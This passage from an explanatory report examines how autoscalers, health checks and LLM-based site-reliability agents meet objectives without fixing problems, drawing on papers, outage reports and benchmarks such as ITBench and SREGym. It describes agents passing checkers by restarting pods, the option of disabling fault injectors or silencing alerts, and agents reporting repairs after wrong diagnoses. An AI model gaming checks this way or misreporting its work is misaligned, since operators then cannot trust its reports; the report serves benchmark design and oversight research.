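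In the steadier replay, users got worse service while the controller met its target, which resembles gaming, but the indicator got worse too, and the operator had chosen to accept up to 5% bad requests. The risk is that a team may set a loose objective because its service usually does much better, without expecting a controller to use the margin. An autoscaler like BACC will use that margin to save resources. The results combine errors with slow answers, so they do not show how many of the 230,000 users' requests went unanswered and how many only took longer than half a second.

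Li, Sabetzadeh and Nejati (2026), in *Genetic Programming for Self-Adaptive Auto-Scaling of Microservices*, go further in treating service above the target as waste. Their AutoSLO system generates formulas for the number of copies to run, keeps the best and recombines them. It ranks formulas predicted to meet the objective only by how few copies they use. For a chatbot with a 95% success target, a formula that runs one copy and answers 95% of requests beats one that runs two and answers them all. The paper gives a 98% success rate as an example of over-provisioning.

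AutoSLO used an average of 1.57 copies for the chatbot, compared with 2.93 for the standard autoscaler. It also violated the objective an average of 2.8 times per run of about an hour, while the standard autoscaler never did. AutoSLO corrected each violation within two minutes.

The experimenters judged their other test system, a web shop, by latency alone. They chose success rate for the chatbot because it began returning errors near its capacity instead of slowing down. A controller trained on latency would have had little information about the chatbot's main way of failing.

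### Controllers that refuse requests openly

An admission controller decides which requests to accept, so its designers have to treat refusals as a result worth measuring. Xu and Colmenares (2023), in *Admission Control with Response Time Objectives for Low-latency Online Data Systems*, describe Bouncer, a load shedder for a graph database at LinkedIn. Bouncer follows a fixed rule that uses recent measurements. For each incoming query, it estimates:

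response time = (expected work in the queue / number of processes handling queries) + processing time for this type of query

Bouncer estimates a query's latency twice, once with the median processing time and once with the 90th percentile. If either estimate exceeds its target, Bouncer rejects the query immediately, which gives the client time to try something else. The latency objective covers only the queries that Bouncer admits, so Xu and Colmenares report rejections alongside latency. Bouncer rejected 15% to 30% fewer queries than the other policies they tested, and it kept the latency of admitted queries at or near the targets when the other policies did not.

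The overall rejection rate can be accurate and still not reveal a serious failure. Xu and Colmenares sent a heavy load of fast and slow queries, with the same latency targets, to an experimental cluster. In a one-second interval, Bouncer rejected about 99% of the slow queries and less than 10% of the fast ones. The fast queries kept the queue long enough that almost every slow query would have missed its target. If slow queries made up 5% of the traffic, the overall rejection rate would be below 15%, even though one feature of the database had almost stopped working.

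The designers propose two remedies. One admits a small share of every query type, such as 1%, regardless of the estimates. The other gives extra chances to types with a below-average acceptance rate. Both can prevent a query type from being shut out, but they slightly increase total rejections and make some admitted queries miss their targets. A learned controller rewarded only for low latency and few rejections would therefore earn more reward by abandoning them.

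### Why gaming could go unreported

None of these papers documents a trained autoscaler gaming its reward. Bouncer's treatment of slow queries is the closest observed case, but it came from a handwritten rule, and its designers reported it themselves. The reward formulas favor losing half of all requests, but no controller in these experiments acted on that.

Gaming of this kind may be rare in autoscalers because most can only change capacity. Running too few copies of a service usually slows the requests it still serves, so a latency term in the objective discourages it. That protection would disappear if the controller could also refuse traffic.

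The measurements could also conceal gaming, because researchers often evaluate a controller with the quantities they used to train it. If average latency excludes lost requests in both training and evaluation, an exploit will look like an improvement. Averages can hide slow requests too. Shaikh and colleagues tested KEDA, a widely used autoscaler that follows fixed rules, and found that its average latency was within 50 ms in every minute, but its 90th-percentile latency exceeded 50 ms in about 5% of minutes, including 24 in a row on one cluster.

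A controller trained in a simulator cannot learn that timeouts and crashes can improve its score unless the simulator includes them. Su and colleagues trained their own versions of FIRM and a related system, AWARE, in a simulator that calculated latency from the M/M/1 queueing model. On the real system, the FIRM version never changed its allocation, though latency stayed below the 200 ms target. The AWARE version let 99th-percentile latency reach 556 ms during bursts, an ordinary failure that was visible in the latency indicator.

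Researchers may also find exploits during development and remove them before publication. Shaikh and colleagues chose their weights by repeated tuning and say their reward prevents "degenerate provisioning behavior common to standard RL formulations", but they give no examples of that behavior. A description of the rewards that researchers rejected, and how the controllers behaved under them, would be better evidence about gaming than the performance of the final version.

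## Incident reports from conventional automation

Companies often publish an incident report, or post-mortem, after a large outage. Many of these reports describe autoscalers, load balancers and health checks that followed their rules while users could not reach the service. Engineers wrote the rules in advance, so none of these systems could have knowingly taken a shortcut. Each case involves blind feedback, an incomplete objective or both.

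### Load shedding and traffic routing

One of the clearest examples is a fictional case that Google wrote for teaching, in which the load balancer of a clothes shop called Dressy keeps sending traffic to region A even though that region is refusing it. The load balancer's feedback doesn't account for the refusals, so they eventually make region A look ten times as efficient as the others.

Because load shedding can also keep an autoscaler from adding machines, Google recommends setting the thresholds so that scaling starts first. The Dressy example explains the mechanism well but doesn't show how often it occurs.

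The same chapter describes a real overload in the mobile game Pokémon GO, which launched in the summer of 2016. When its developer, Niantic, moved the game to Google's global load balancer, the two companies discovered that demand was three times what they had observed before. Niantic's front-end servers could not accept all the connections, and its monitoring of inbound requests did not record the ones they refused. A success rate calculated from those records would have left out the players who could not connect. Both companies concluded that they should measure load as close to the player's device as possible.

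### Autoscalers that measure the wrong resource

The messaging service Slack went down on 4 January 2021, the first working day of the year for many users. Slack traced the outage to a network hub run by its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The hub did not scale up fast enough and began losing data.

Slack's autoscaler monitors processor use on its web servers and the share of their worker threads that are busy. Each thread handles one request at a time. As the network slowed down, threads spent longer waiting for other servers to reply. A waiting thread uses almost no processor time, so processor use fell and the autoscaler removed servers just as Slack was running short of them.

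An example with invented figures shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a server has 16 processor cores and 100 threads, and receives 500 requests a second. Each request needs 20 ms of processor time and normally takes 100 ms in total. These requests keep 50 threads and 10 cores busy, so processor use is 63%. If slow replies stretch each request to one second, the 100 threads can finish only 100 requests a second. Processor use drops to 13%, although the server fails to handle four requests in five. The Kubernetes rule, with a target of 60% processor use, would cut ten such servers to three.

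Slack's autoscaler soon reversed the decision because its other signal, thread use, was rising. It tried to add 1,200 servers between 7:01 and 7:15 a.m. Pacific time, but the program that sets up new servers depended on the same failing network, and it hit a limit on open files and an AWS quota. Most of the new servers never started work, yet they counted toward the autoscaler's maximum. The failed attempt to add servers probably did more harm than the brief removal, although the removal also disconnected engineers who were logged in to investigate.

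Slack became unavailable around 7:00. By 9:15 it was slow but usable, and errors returned to normal by 10:40, after AWS engineers added network capacity by hand. Slack decided to move its monitoring dashboards, which had failed along with the network, and to test its set-up program regularly under heavy load. It also promised to review its autoscaling and health-check settings. The autoscaling feedback was blind to causes, since removing servers would tend to push processor use back up toward its target whatever had made it fall.

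GitHub had a similar problem on 17 August 2026. Some of its services run alongside a sidecar, a helper program that handles their network traffic. When traffic reached a new peak, a sidecar hit its limit on simultaneous requests and did not scale up. Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026) quotes GitHub's explanation, a "misconfigured policy that watched host service but not sidecar limits". The main service presumably still appeared to have enough capacity.

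The overload spread to the load balancers and then to the authentication system that many GitHub services share. The outage lasted seven hours and 47 minutes. At the peak, according to StatusCake, about 20% of web and API traffic failed, along with roughly half of archive and raw-file downloads. GitHub (2026) says in its availability report for August that its remedies include correcting the autoscaling policies to account for the sidecars.

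An autoscaler can also fail because it has no data. *Post-mortem*, from the autoscaling vendor Judoscale, describes a customer who sent measurements dated far in the future. The software treated that date as the latest period for every customer. It found no measurements from the other customers for that period, so it added no capacity for 12 hours. The rule for removing capacity was unaffected, so customers' services could shrink but not grow. The autoscaler had treated missing data as a sign that no action was needed, much as the FIRM controller's reward does when no messages arrive.

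On 7 May 2026, a large database migration at GitHub caused several backup copies of the database to fall behind. Those copies served no user traffic, but a safeguard slowed all writes to the database until they caught up. For about two hours, pull requests (proposed code changes) started no new sessions of GitHub's coding agent, and sessions of its review agent fell by about half. GitHub (2026) says the safeguard acted "correctly" and plans to make the background work more tolerant of such delays. The safeguard did follow its rule, but this is another case of blind feedback because the rule did not distinguish copies that users depended on from copies that they did not.

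### Health checks that remove working servers

Load balancers drop servers that fail their health checks, so every server still in use has passed, even if most of the capacity is gone.

A similar failure occurred in AWS's Northern Virginia region on 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the trouble began the night before, when a timing error in an automated system erased a database service's internet address. During the recovery, AWS began using new servers before their network settings had arrived. Some health checks alternated between failing and passing, even though the servers and load balancers were working. These changing results overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took working capacity out of service.

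Applications without enough remaining capacity had connection errors. The failures also contributed to problems at Amazon's call-center service, where some callers heard busy tones or silence. The load-balancer errors began at 5:30 a.m. Pacific time. At 9:36, engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy servers back and, according to AWS, resolved the errors. But AWS lists the problem as ending at 2:09 p.m., when engineers switched failover back on.

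The failover could not distinguish a broken server from a broken check, so this was blind feedback. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove, which is valuable because the harm grows quickly with each removal. If three groups of servers each run at 60% of capacity, losing one group raises the load on the others to 90%. Losing two leaves the last group with 180% of the load it can handle.

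Servers can also fail a health check because of a fault elsewhere. On 29 September 2026, a routine deployment in Microsoft's Sweden Central region cleared the caches of an internal service at a busy time. Microsoft's *Azure status history* reports that traffic to a backend service used by Azure OpenAI, which runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's cloud customers, rose to about 20 times its normal level. The surge used up the network connections. Each copy of the backend service had to connect to a database to pass its health check, so those that could not connect failed and restarted automatically. The restarts left fewer copies to handle the traffic, and retries added to it.

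Customers had slow or failed requests from 10:03 to 15:58 UTC. Engineers found that the database was healthy, and they tried adding copies, memory and processing power without success. At 15:40 they changed the health check so that it no longer depended on a remote connection, and service recovered within 18 minutes. Microsoft kept that change and is adding limits on incoming traffic. It says the surge triggered the outage, but that the outage lasted so long mainly because the health check responded to lost connections regardless of their cause.

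A memory limit caused a similar cycle at Spotify in April 2025. According to Spotify's *Incident Report*, all the programs that receive its incoming traffic crashed at once. Each replacement received so much traffic that it exceeded its memory limit. Kubernetes then shut it down, and the cycle repeated.

### Health checks that pass broken servers

On 30 September 2026, the day after the Sweden outage, Microsoft was updating the ExpressRoute gateways that connect customers' own networks to its cloud. Each gateway has redundant instances, so one can carry traffic while another restarts. The update system waited for a restarted instance to count as healthy before updating the next. But instances counted as healthy before they had restored their routes, and the service that supplied the routes was overloaded. The system then restarted the other instance, and some customers lost their connections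 because neither instance had the routes it needed.

After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, the gateways fell back on stored copies of their settings. Microsoft's timeline shows them reconnecting at 22:36 UTC, about two hours after the wider incident began. The objective was incomplete because a gateway could count as "healthy" without being able to carry traffic. Microsoft plans to make the health check cover routing by March 2027.

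A check can also end too early. Azure Front Door is Microsoft's network for delivering websites and applications from servers near their users. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe how it distributes new settings in stages, continuing only if errors and latency stay within strict limits. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration passed every stage because the servers crashed only later, when they ran a clean-up task. By then the rollout had updated the "last known good" copy that the system uses for automatic recovery.

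The crashes affected every application on the network, including Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customer websites (InfoQ, 2025). Parametrix's *Azure AFD Outage* (2025) gives the duration as 15:45 to 00:05 UTC, or eight hours and 20 minutes. A feedback effect made the outage worse. Microsoft said in a statement quoted by The Stack that as unhealthy servers dropped out, traffic became unevenly distributed among the healthy ones.

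The original fault was an incomplete objective, since the checks covered the servers' condition only during the rollout. Microsoft changed the servers to finish processing a configuration before reporting success, and lengthened the rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45. It also planned to give each server a separate process to test new settings before the main program loaded them.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

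In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Bronson, Charapko and colleagues describe metastable failures, in which a trigger overloads a system and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone. The root cause is often a feature meant to improve efficiency or reliability, such as automatic retries. *Metastable failures in the wild* (2023) describes a survey of 600 public incident reports that identified 21 metastable outages, with retries accounting for more than half of the effects that sustained them.

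Take the earlier example of a server that can finish 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. Suppose clients give up after one second and try again up to twice, and the server keeps working on requests whose clients have left. Normally, every request succeeds the first time. If a brief surge creates a backlog of more than one second, every request times out and clients send each one three times:

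attempts during overload = 800 × 3 = 2,400 a second

After the surge ends, clients still send 2,400 attempts a second. The server finishes 1,000 of these each second, all too late, so the backlog keeps growing. The same underlying demand can therefore produce normal service or complete failure, depending on what happened earlier.

Shedding can break this loop. If the server admits only 900 attempts a second, the backlog shrinks by 100 a second. Once the wait falls below one second, answers arrive in time and clients stop retrying. Attempts return to 800 a second, and the server can admit them all. Restarting the server discards the backlog immediately, but the backlog may form again if retries keep arriving at the same rate. Shedding would still score better here under an objective that counts refusals as failures, because every request fails without shedding.

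The Pokémon GO app retried failed requests immediately and then at fixed intervals, so when many players received errors at once, their retries arrived together. These spikes reached 20 times the previous global peak. With Niantic's permission, Google capped the traffic that its load balancers accepted, which gave Niantic time to restore the game and add capacity. Niantic then changed the app to wait longer after each failure and to vary the delay at random.

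During the October 2025 AWS outage, after the database service recovered, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had to re-establish contact with a very large number of them. Attempts took so long that they expired before finishing, and each expired attempt added more work to the queue. At 4:14 a.m., engineers throttled incoming work and began restarting selected hosts, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 a.m., the system was back in contact with every server.

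Restarts worked at AWS because they cleared the backlog that was sustaining the failure. In Sweden, a restarted copy ran into the same shortage of connections and failed its check again. An automated rule that restarts anything unhealthy cannot distinguish these situations without information about the cause of the overload.

During GitHub's August outage, a bug caused Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software, to send repeated requests whenever a particular reply was slow. Traffic to the service that issues access tokens for GitHub's Copilot assistant rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Engineers blocked the requests, then gradually let them back in. Brooker cites Bronson and colleagues, who argue that the feedback loop is the root cause of such a failure, since many triggers can start it. GitHub plans to limit retries as well as add capacity, which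 is consistent with that argument.

Slack's outage on 22 February 2022 had a different feedback loop. *Slack's Incident on 2-22-22* (Nolan, 2022) describes a program called Mcrib that maintains the list of cache servers, which hold copies of frequently used data. A routine software upgrade made these servers briefly disappear from the directory, one after another, and Mcrib promptly replaced each missing server with an empty spare. As the caches emptied, more requests went to the database, which became too slow to refill the caches. Engineers paused the upgrade, but the overload continued.

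Slack limited the number of people who could start the app. Most people trying to connect could not, but those already connected had close to normal service. Engineers first raised the limit too far and the errors returned, so they then raised it in smaller steps. They also rewrote an inefficient database query and later changed the upgrade procedure.

Mcrib was faster and more efficient than the system it replaced, and Nolan concludes that this efficiency made the outage worse. Mcrib's objective covered whether each position in the cache had a working server but not whether enough servers held data. Slack's temporary limit shut out one group of users to protect the rest, as LinkedIn's Bouncer shut out slow queries, but Slack's engineers chose the group deliberately and watched the results.

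On 19 May 2026, a surge of jobs at the code-hosting company GitLab was filling a database's memory. The jobs send customers their audit records, which log who did what. An earlier attempt to reduce the load by deferring the jobs appears to have made the surge worse, because the deferral system kept putting them back in the queue. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2026) reports that the system went from adding about 20 jobs a second to adding hundreds.

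An engineer then switched from deferring the jobs to dropping them. Memory use began to fall three minutes later, and GitLab avoided a wider outage. But customers who used this feature lost about three hours of records. GitLab considers the decision correct, and it probably was, given that a similar overload had caused a severe outage a week earlier. GitLab plans to prevent the system from deferring these jobs again. An objective based only on website errors would not have reflected the missing records, so the response would have counted as a complete success.

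### Overriding a check

None of the incidents described here involved automation disabling a check or silencing an alert to meet its objective. The closest harmful case was a manual clean-up by Microsoft engineers on 9 October 2025, 20 days before the larger Azure Front Door outage. They were removing faulty settings that the protection system had already blocked, but their work bypassed that system and allowed the settings to spread. Tiwari and colleagues estimate the effect on availability at about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft has since changed its tools so that clean-up work must pass the same checks as any other change.

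Ignoring a check can also help users. Slack's load balancers have a "panic mode" that sends traffic to every server when many of them fail their health checks. During the January 2021 outage, this automatic override helped restore service, because many of the failures came from the network. AWS engineers achieved something similar by switching off failover, and Microsoft's engineers in Sweden did so by removing the database connection from the health check.

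In the cases where overriding a check helped, many of the failing servers could still do useful work, or restarting them could not fix the problem. In the October 9 case, the check had correctly identified dangerous settings. An investigator could not tell these cases apart from a log showing only that someone had overridden a check, and would also need to find out whether the check was right.

### What incident reports leave out

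Companies choose which outages to publish and how much to explain. AWS promises a public summary when a problem has "broad and significant customer impact" and meets certain technical conditions. Its list contains 18 summaries of events between April 2011 and October 2025. A load shedder that needlessly refused a few percent of requests for months would probably not qualify. For the same reason, the 21 metastable outages found among 600 public reports are not a reliable basis for estimating how common such failures are.

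The reports also vary in how much detail they give. The Stack found that Slack initially published only a much-shortened note about its January 2021 outage and provided the full analysis on request. The Pragmatic Engineer describes a report by the hosting company Heroku as long but lacking in specifics. Surfing Complexity criticizes GitHub's report on August 17 for listing the engineers' actions without explaining how they worked out what was wrong.

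Accounts of the same outage can differ on its cause. In GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), the company's chief technology officer attributes the failure to a lack of capacity and says it did not result from "a code or configuration change". GitHub's technical explanation refers to a misconfigured autoscaling policy, a mismatch noted in jmason.ie's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026). Both statements could be true, because the policy may have been wrong long before the outage. But anyone who read only the executive's account would probably classify the incident as a capacity shortage and miss the blind feedback.

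Successful gaming is especially unlikely to appear in these reports, because companies usually investigate only after an alarm or a complaint. GitHub (2025) reports that a faulty rate limiter refused every Copilot request for 25 minutes in September 2025, returning code 403 ("forbidden"). Google's example rule counts only codes from 500 to 599 as failures, so the success rate under that rule would have been 100% throughout. Users would probably complain about a total outage anyway, but they might not if a limiter refused only one request in 50.

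GitHub has since acknowledged that its large number of successful page views could hide failed merges, reviews and comments, which are less frequent. In August 2026 it began to track these failures separately. It also added customer-support reports to its automatic detection of serious incidents. These changes should expose some failures that the old indicators hid, but they cannot show how many earlier failures went unreported.

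## Agents graded by alerts and system health

Benchmarks can reveal gaming that incident reports would miss, because the experimenters choose the fault and record every command the agent runs. But an agent can sometimes game the benchmark too, by satisfying the checker, the program that determines whether it passed, without repairing anything.

### How a live-fault benchmark works

One of the 90 problems in *SREGym* uses a small social network application. The benchmark installs it on Kubernetes and sends it simulated user traffic. A fault injector then gives one service the wrong network port, so requests to that service fail. The agent can read metrics, logs and traces, and can change the system with Kubernetes' ordinary command-line tool. It submits a written diagnosis, attempts a repair and reports when it has finished. A checker then inspects the running system.

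Another language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions. Three are about whether the agent named the right component, three about whether it described the fault correctly, and three about whether it got the extent of the damage right. A diagnosis needs at least seven yes answers to pass. The grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

Some runs also include noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as another program crashing and restarting. An agent may mistake these for the problem it has to solve.

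### What counts as fixed

Benchmarks differ most in how they test whether a mitigation has worked. Microsoft's AIOpsLab, an open-source framework for developing and evaluating operations agents, appears to check mainly whether the application's services are running again. ITBench, which IBM researchers and others built, mainly checks whether the alert has cleared. SREGym has a separate checker for each problem. It tests whether the injected fault is gone and whether the system has recovered, using measurements such as the share of user requests that succeed.

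A program set to the wrong port can keep running, so a test that checked only whether programs were running might pass the system before the agent had done anything. A test that checked only alerts would detect the fault if an alert covered the failing requests, but it would also pass an agent that silenced the alert. Testing the port setting and the requests themselves avoids both errors, but someone has to write a new test for every fault.

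### Faults that disappeared on restart

Stratus is the clearest case of a weak checker inflating an agent's score. It is an SRE agent that divides detection, diagnosis, mitigation and undoing failed changes among several language-model agents. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran it on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It solved 9 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems (50%), while the benchmark's reference agent, using the same model, had a success rate of 9.2%.

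Chen and colleagues inspected the records and found that Stratus had solved eight problems by restarting the failing pods one by one. Pods are the units in which Kubernetes runs containers, and Kubernetes usually creates a new pod when someone deletes an old one. ITBench's fault injector had attached each of these faults to a particular pod and did not detect its replacement, so the restarts removed the faults and cleared the alerts. The designers say that Stratus "exploits" this behavior and that the strategy may not work in reality, especially against misconfigurations and faulty hardware.

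Without those eight problems, Stratus solved one of the remaining ten, about the same rate as the reference agent. The comparison is rough because restarts may have helped the reference agent too.

Chen and colleagues also tested versions of Stratus with parts removed. The full version can undo a failed attempt and try again from the original state.

| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
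|---|---|---|
| Full version | 69% | 50% |
| Retries without undoing | 23% | 50% |
| One attempt only | 15% | 11% |

Removing the undo step cut Stratus's successes on AIOpsLab from nine to three but made no difference on ITBench. The designers found that Stratus had dealt with the real causes or triggers on AIOpsLab. On ITBench, it could restart pods repeatedly without needing to undo much, and it easily spotted and corrected many of its other changes, such as switching to a nonexistent software image.

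Retries mattered on both benchmarks. After each attempt, Stratus checks its work, including whether the alert has cleared. Since ITBench graded mainly on alerts, Stratus could keep trying until it passed something close to the benchmark's own test.

Whether this was gaming depends on whether we consider the test system or the benchmark. The fault in the test system really had gone, so the cleared alert was probably accurate. The benchmark score was misleading, because it was supposed to measure whether Stratus could repair the kinds of faults that occur in production. The published results don't show that Stratus had detected the flaw in the injector. Restarting a failing program is an ordinary first response, and an agent that tried it without detecting the flaw would have earned the same score. The evidence fits an incomplete objective better than deliberate use of the flaw.

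The flaw would matter more if developers trained agents on such a benchmark. Microsoft suggests that AIOpsLab could serve as a "gym" that generates training examples, and SREGym's developers want theirs to support reinforcement learning. An agent rewarded for clearing alerts on these 18 problems would learn to restart pods before investigating, and could do the same on systems where the fault comes back after a restart.

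### Fault injectors that agents could find

*SREGym* later described the same weakness, saying that a generic restart loop can clear the alert in 8 of the 18 problems "without fixing the defect". It cites the Stratus study for this figure, and the two papers share several authors, so this is not a second measurement. Chen and colleagues say that the restart removed the simulated fault, whereas *SREGym* says that it left the defect in place. Both descriptions make sense if "the defect" means the real-world problem that the simulation represented.

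SREGym reports that the fault injectors in both AIOpsLab and ITBench run as pods that an agent can identify and disable. An agent could list everything running on the test system, find the program causing the fault, and switch it off. The paper does not report an agent doing this.

For some problems, switching off the fault injector may be the only solution. Six of ITBench's 36 reliability scenarios use Chaos Mesh, a tool that produces symptoms such as lost network packets or stopped programs. There is no underlying defect for the agent to repair, and the symptoms continue until someone stops the tool. A checker therefore cannot distinguish cheating from success in these scenarios.

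SREGym uses a proxy to hide its injectors from agents, and it mostly creates real defects, such as a wrong setting or a missing variable. Its checkers examine the live system instead of the alerts. These changes remove the known loopholes, but each of the 90 problems has a handwritten checker that could contain others.

### Healthy pods and failing requests

An agent also has to decide for itself when to stop, and a weak test at that point can lead it to report a repair that users would not notice. Stratus stops only when three checks pass:

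stop if (the alert has cleared) and (user requests succeed) and (system components are healthy)

An AIOpsLab problem shows why one check is not enough. The experimenters configured a service in a hotel-booking application to start the wrong program. The program ran without crashing, so Kubernetes reported every pod as healthy, even though the program could not do the job the rest of the application needed.

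During its first round of checks, Stratus confirmed that the pods were running normally. It then sent simulated user requests for ten seconds, and 115 of the 117 requests returned an error, revealing a failure that the health check had missed. Chen and colleagues do not show the result of the alert check, so it is unclear whether an agent that relied on alerts would have stopped too early.

Stratus resumed work, found the wrong program and replaced it. In the second round, all 120 simulated requests succeeded. The whole problem took about 11 minutes.

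This is the same gap as in Microsoft's ExpressRoute outage, where gateways counted as healthy before they could carry traffic. Stratus, however, had a second measurement, taken from the user's side, and was not allowed to stop while the two differed. Its request check is also stricter than Google's example rule because it counts codes from 400 to 499 as failures, including the 429 responses a load shedder might send.

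The request check has limits of its own. It reads the status code, so a wrong answer with a success code would pass. It also uses a small sample. If a repair left 1% of requests failing at random, the chance of seeing no failures among 120 would be:

0.99^120 ≈ 30%

At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 89%. The check can easily tell a broken service from a working one, but it cannot show that the service meets a 99.9% objective.

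### Successful mitigation after a wrong diagnosis

SREGym grades diagnosis and mitigation separately within the same run, so its results can show how often agents fix a fault that they have misunderstood. It tested four combinations of agent and model, using models from early 2026. Each combination attempted every problem three times with noise and three times without. Mitigation rates ranged from 40.4% to 78.5%.

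The table gives the results without noise. The last column is the share of successful mitigations that followed a wrong diagnosis, calculated from the published rates.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Mitigation rate after a wrong diagnosis | Share of successes with a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 61.5% | 30% |
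| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 54.1% | 20% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 34.6% | 16% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 21.7% | 32% |

Agents that misdiagnosed the fault still fixed it in 22% to 62% of runs. A correct diagnosis raised the mitigation rate by 25 to 46 percentage points across all tests.

Successful runs were more likely to include a wrong diagnosis on harder problems. Thirteen of the 90 problems involve kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as disk errors. On these, without noise, Claude Code mitigated the fault in 29 of 39 runs but diagnosed it correctly in only 11 of those 29. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed the fault correctly in 7 of the 23 runs where it mitigated it, and Codex did so in 6 of 16. A score based on mitigation alone would not have shown how often the agents mitigated these faults without diagnosing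 them correctly.

These figures probably overstate how often an agent repaired something without knowing what it was. The grader can fail a diagnosis that names the right component but gets the details or the extent wrong. The agent also submits its diagnosis before it starts the repair, and it may learn more along the way. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 mitigation attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. It also ran almost four times as many commands to inspect the system after a wrong diagnosis, so it was evidently still investigating. With noise, it often ran out of time and averaged only 1.6 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, and its mitigation rate in those runs fell to 44%.

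*SREGym* identifies two patterns behind the successes. Sometimes the agent matched a familiar symptom to an action that often works, without understanding the cause. In other cases it noticed that the failure had persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. Only the first pattern raises a concern about gaming, but the paper does not report how many successes fit each.

### Symptom-chasing or sound practice

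These results may reflect mistaken diagnosis rather than a tendency to chase symptoms. SREGym reports that all the agents tested tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In one problem, a web shop's front end lacked a required setting, but neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end. Stratus blamed another component's low memory limit and raised it, which did nothing for users.

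In another problem, a database had the wrong password. Agents could see that a basic network connection to the database succeeded while the application's connection failed, which pointed to the password. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but concluded that the cause was a memory shortage.

That agent more likely misdiagnosed the fault than knowingly took a shortcut. It had evidence that the password was wrong but raised a memory limit instead. That could not fix the fault, so the agent gained nothing by ignoring the evidence.

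Human engineers also mitigate first and look for the cause later, which suggests that this can be sound practice. Chen and colleagues argue that engineers can mitigate a failure without first finding its root cause. For example, an operator can move work off a faulty machine without knowing which part has failed.

SREGym's tests for metastable failures, in which an overload outlasts its trigger, show that both readings can apply to the same repair. Each problem combines a visible fault, such as settings that cause excessive retries, with a hidden limit on processor time or memory. The full remedy is to correct both and restart the application to clear the accumulated work. Agents usually found the visible fault, but none identified both. Some still restored the service by correcting the visible fault and restarting. This helped users, so it would have been wrong to fail those agents for restarting.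 But any hidden limit left in place would reduce the system's capacity to absorb the next surge.

On balance, SREGym's results look more like sound practice than gaming, mainly because its checker requires the injected fault to be gone, so an agent that passes by luck has still removed the fault. ITBench's restart results support a less favorable reading because its checker could not distinguish a repair from an action that happened to clear a simulated fault.

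The agent's behavior after service recovers would settle more of these cases. An engineer who restarts a program without knowing why it failed should keep the incident open and record that the cause is unknown. Stratus instead treats the repair as successful once its three checks pass, and a benchmark run normally ends there. An agent that reported "service restored, cause unknown" would get the same mitigation score as one that reported a complete repair. Grading the diagnosis separately helps, but SREGym collects the diagnosis before the repair, so it does not show what the agent would tell its operators afterward.

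### Perfect scores on SREGym-Lite

Scores have risen quickly. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) reported that agents using the leading models of the time resolved 11.4% of its reliability scenarios. In October 2026, the software company Cognition launched an SRE agent called Devin Oncall. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu et al., 2026) reported that it scored 100% on SREGym-Lite, a selection of 17 faults. A run counted only if the agent both identified the root cause and fixed the live system, so the score excludes fixes that followed a wrong diagnosis.

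Devin Oncall scored 100% with both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. CloudThinker, a competing agent, also scored 100% with GPT-6 Astra on the public leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 5, which became available in Devin only months earlier, had a best score of 45.1%, using Claude Code. The agent software also differed, so the improvement is not due to the models alone.

Agents had scored lower on a test of diagnosis alone. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched ITBench-AA, in which the agent reads a saved snapshot of an incident, names the components responsible, and loses marks for naming extra ones. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, according to Hugging Face. The agent can't restart anything or silence an alert in a snapshot, so it can't use the loopholes in ITBench's mitigation problems. It also can't test an explanation by changing something and watching the result. These models are older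 than the ones that scored 100% on SREGym-Lite, so the gap between the two scores reflects progress as well as a different task.

A perfect score on 17 faults leaves some statistical uncertainty. An agent with an 84% chance of solving each new fault would still solve 17 in a row about 5% of the time. Repeating the same 17 faults would show whether the agent is consistent, but little about how it handles other faults. Even SREGym's full set of 90 problems covers only 2.5% of the 3,623 combinations of fault and component the system can produce.

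Production systems are also much larger. SREGym's biggest application has 40 small services, while companies such as Uber and Netflix run thousands. SREGym's developers say that a high score is necessary but not sufficient evidence that an agent is safe to give access to production. In their launch announcement, Rachleff and colleagues acknowledge that agents in production "still stop at the first plausible root cause". Cognition added a second agent to check the first one's reasoning for errors such as dismissing contradictory measurements.

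SREGym-Lite can no longer rank the best agents, so researchers will have to compare them on newer tests such as *Incident-Arena* (2026). SREGym-Lite scores reveal even less about gaming, because an agent that can repair every fault has little reason to take a shortcut. Harder faults alone would not show what an agent does under pressure to meet a target. To test whether an agent would take a shortcut, experimenters need problems where repairing the fault is slow, costly or outside the agent's permissions, and where silencing the alert is easy.

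## Agents graded on whether the repair lasts and stays in bounds

A checker that examines a service only once, when an agent reports success, will pass a repair that disappears at the next restart. It may also pass a repair that cleared a backlog by deleting customers' orders. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore keep testing after the agent has stopped, or check what else it changed. When an agent falsely reports success, their results also help to show whether it knew the fault remained or was too quick to believe that its repair had worked.

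### Two gates

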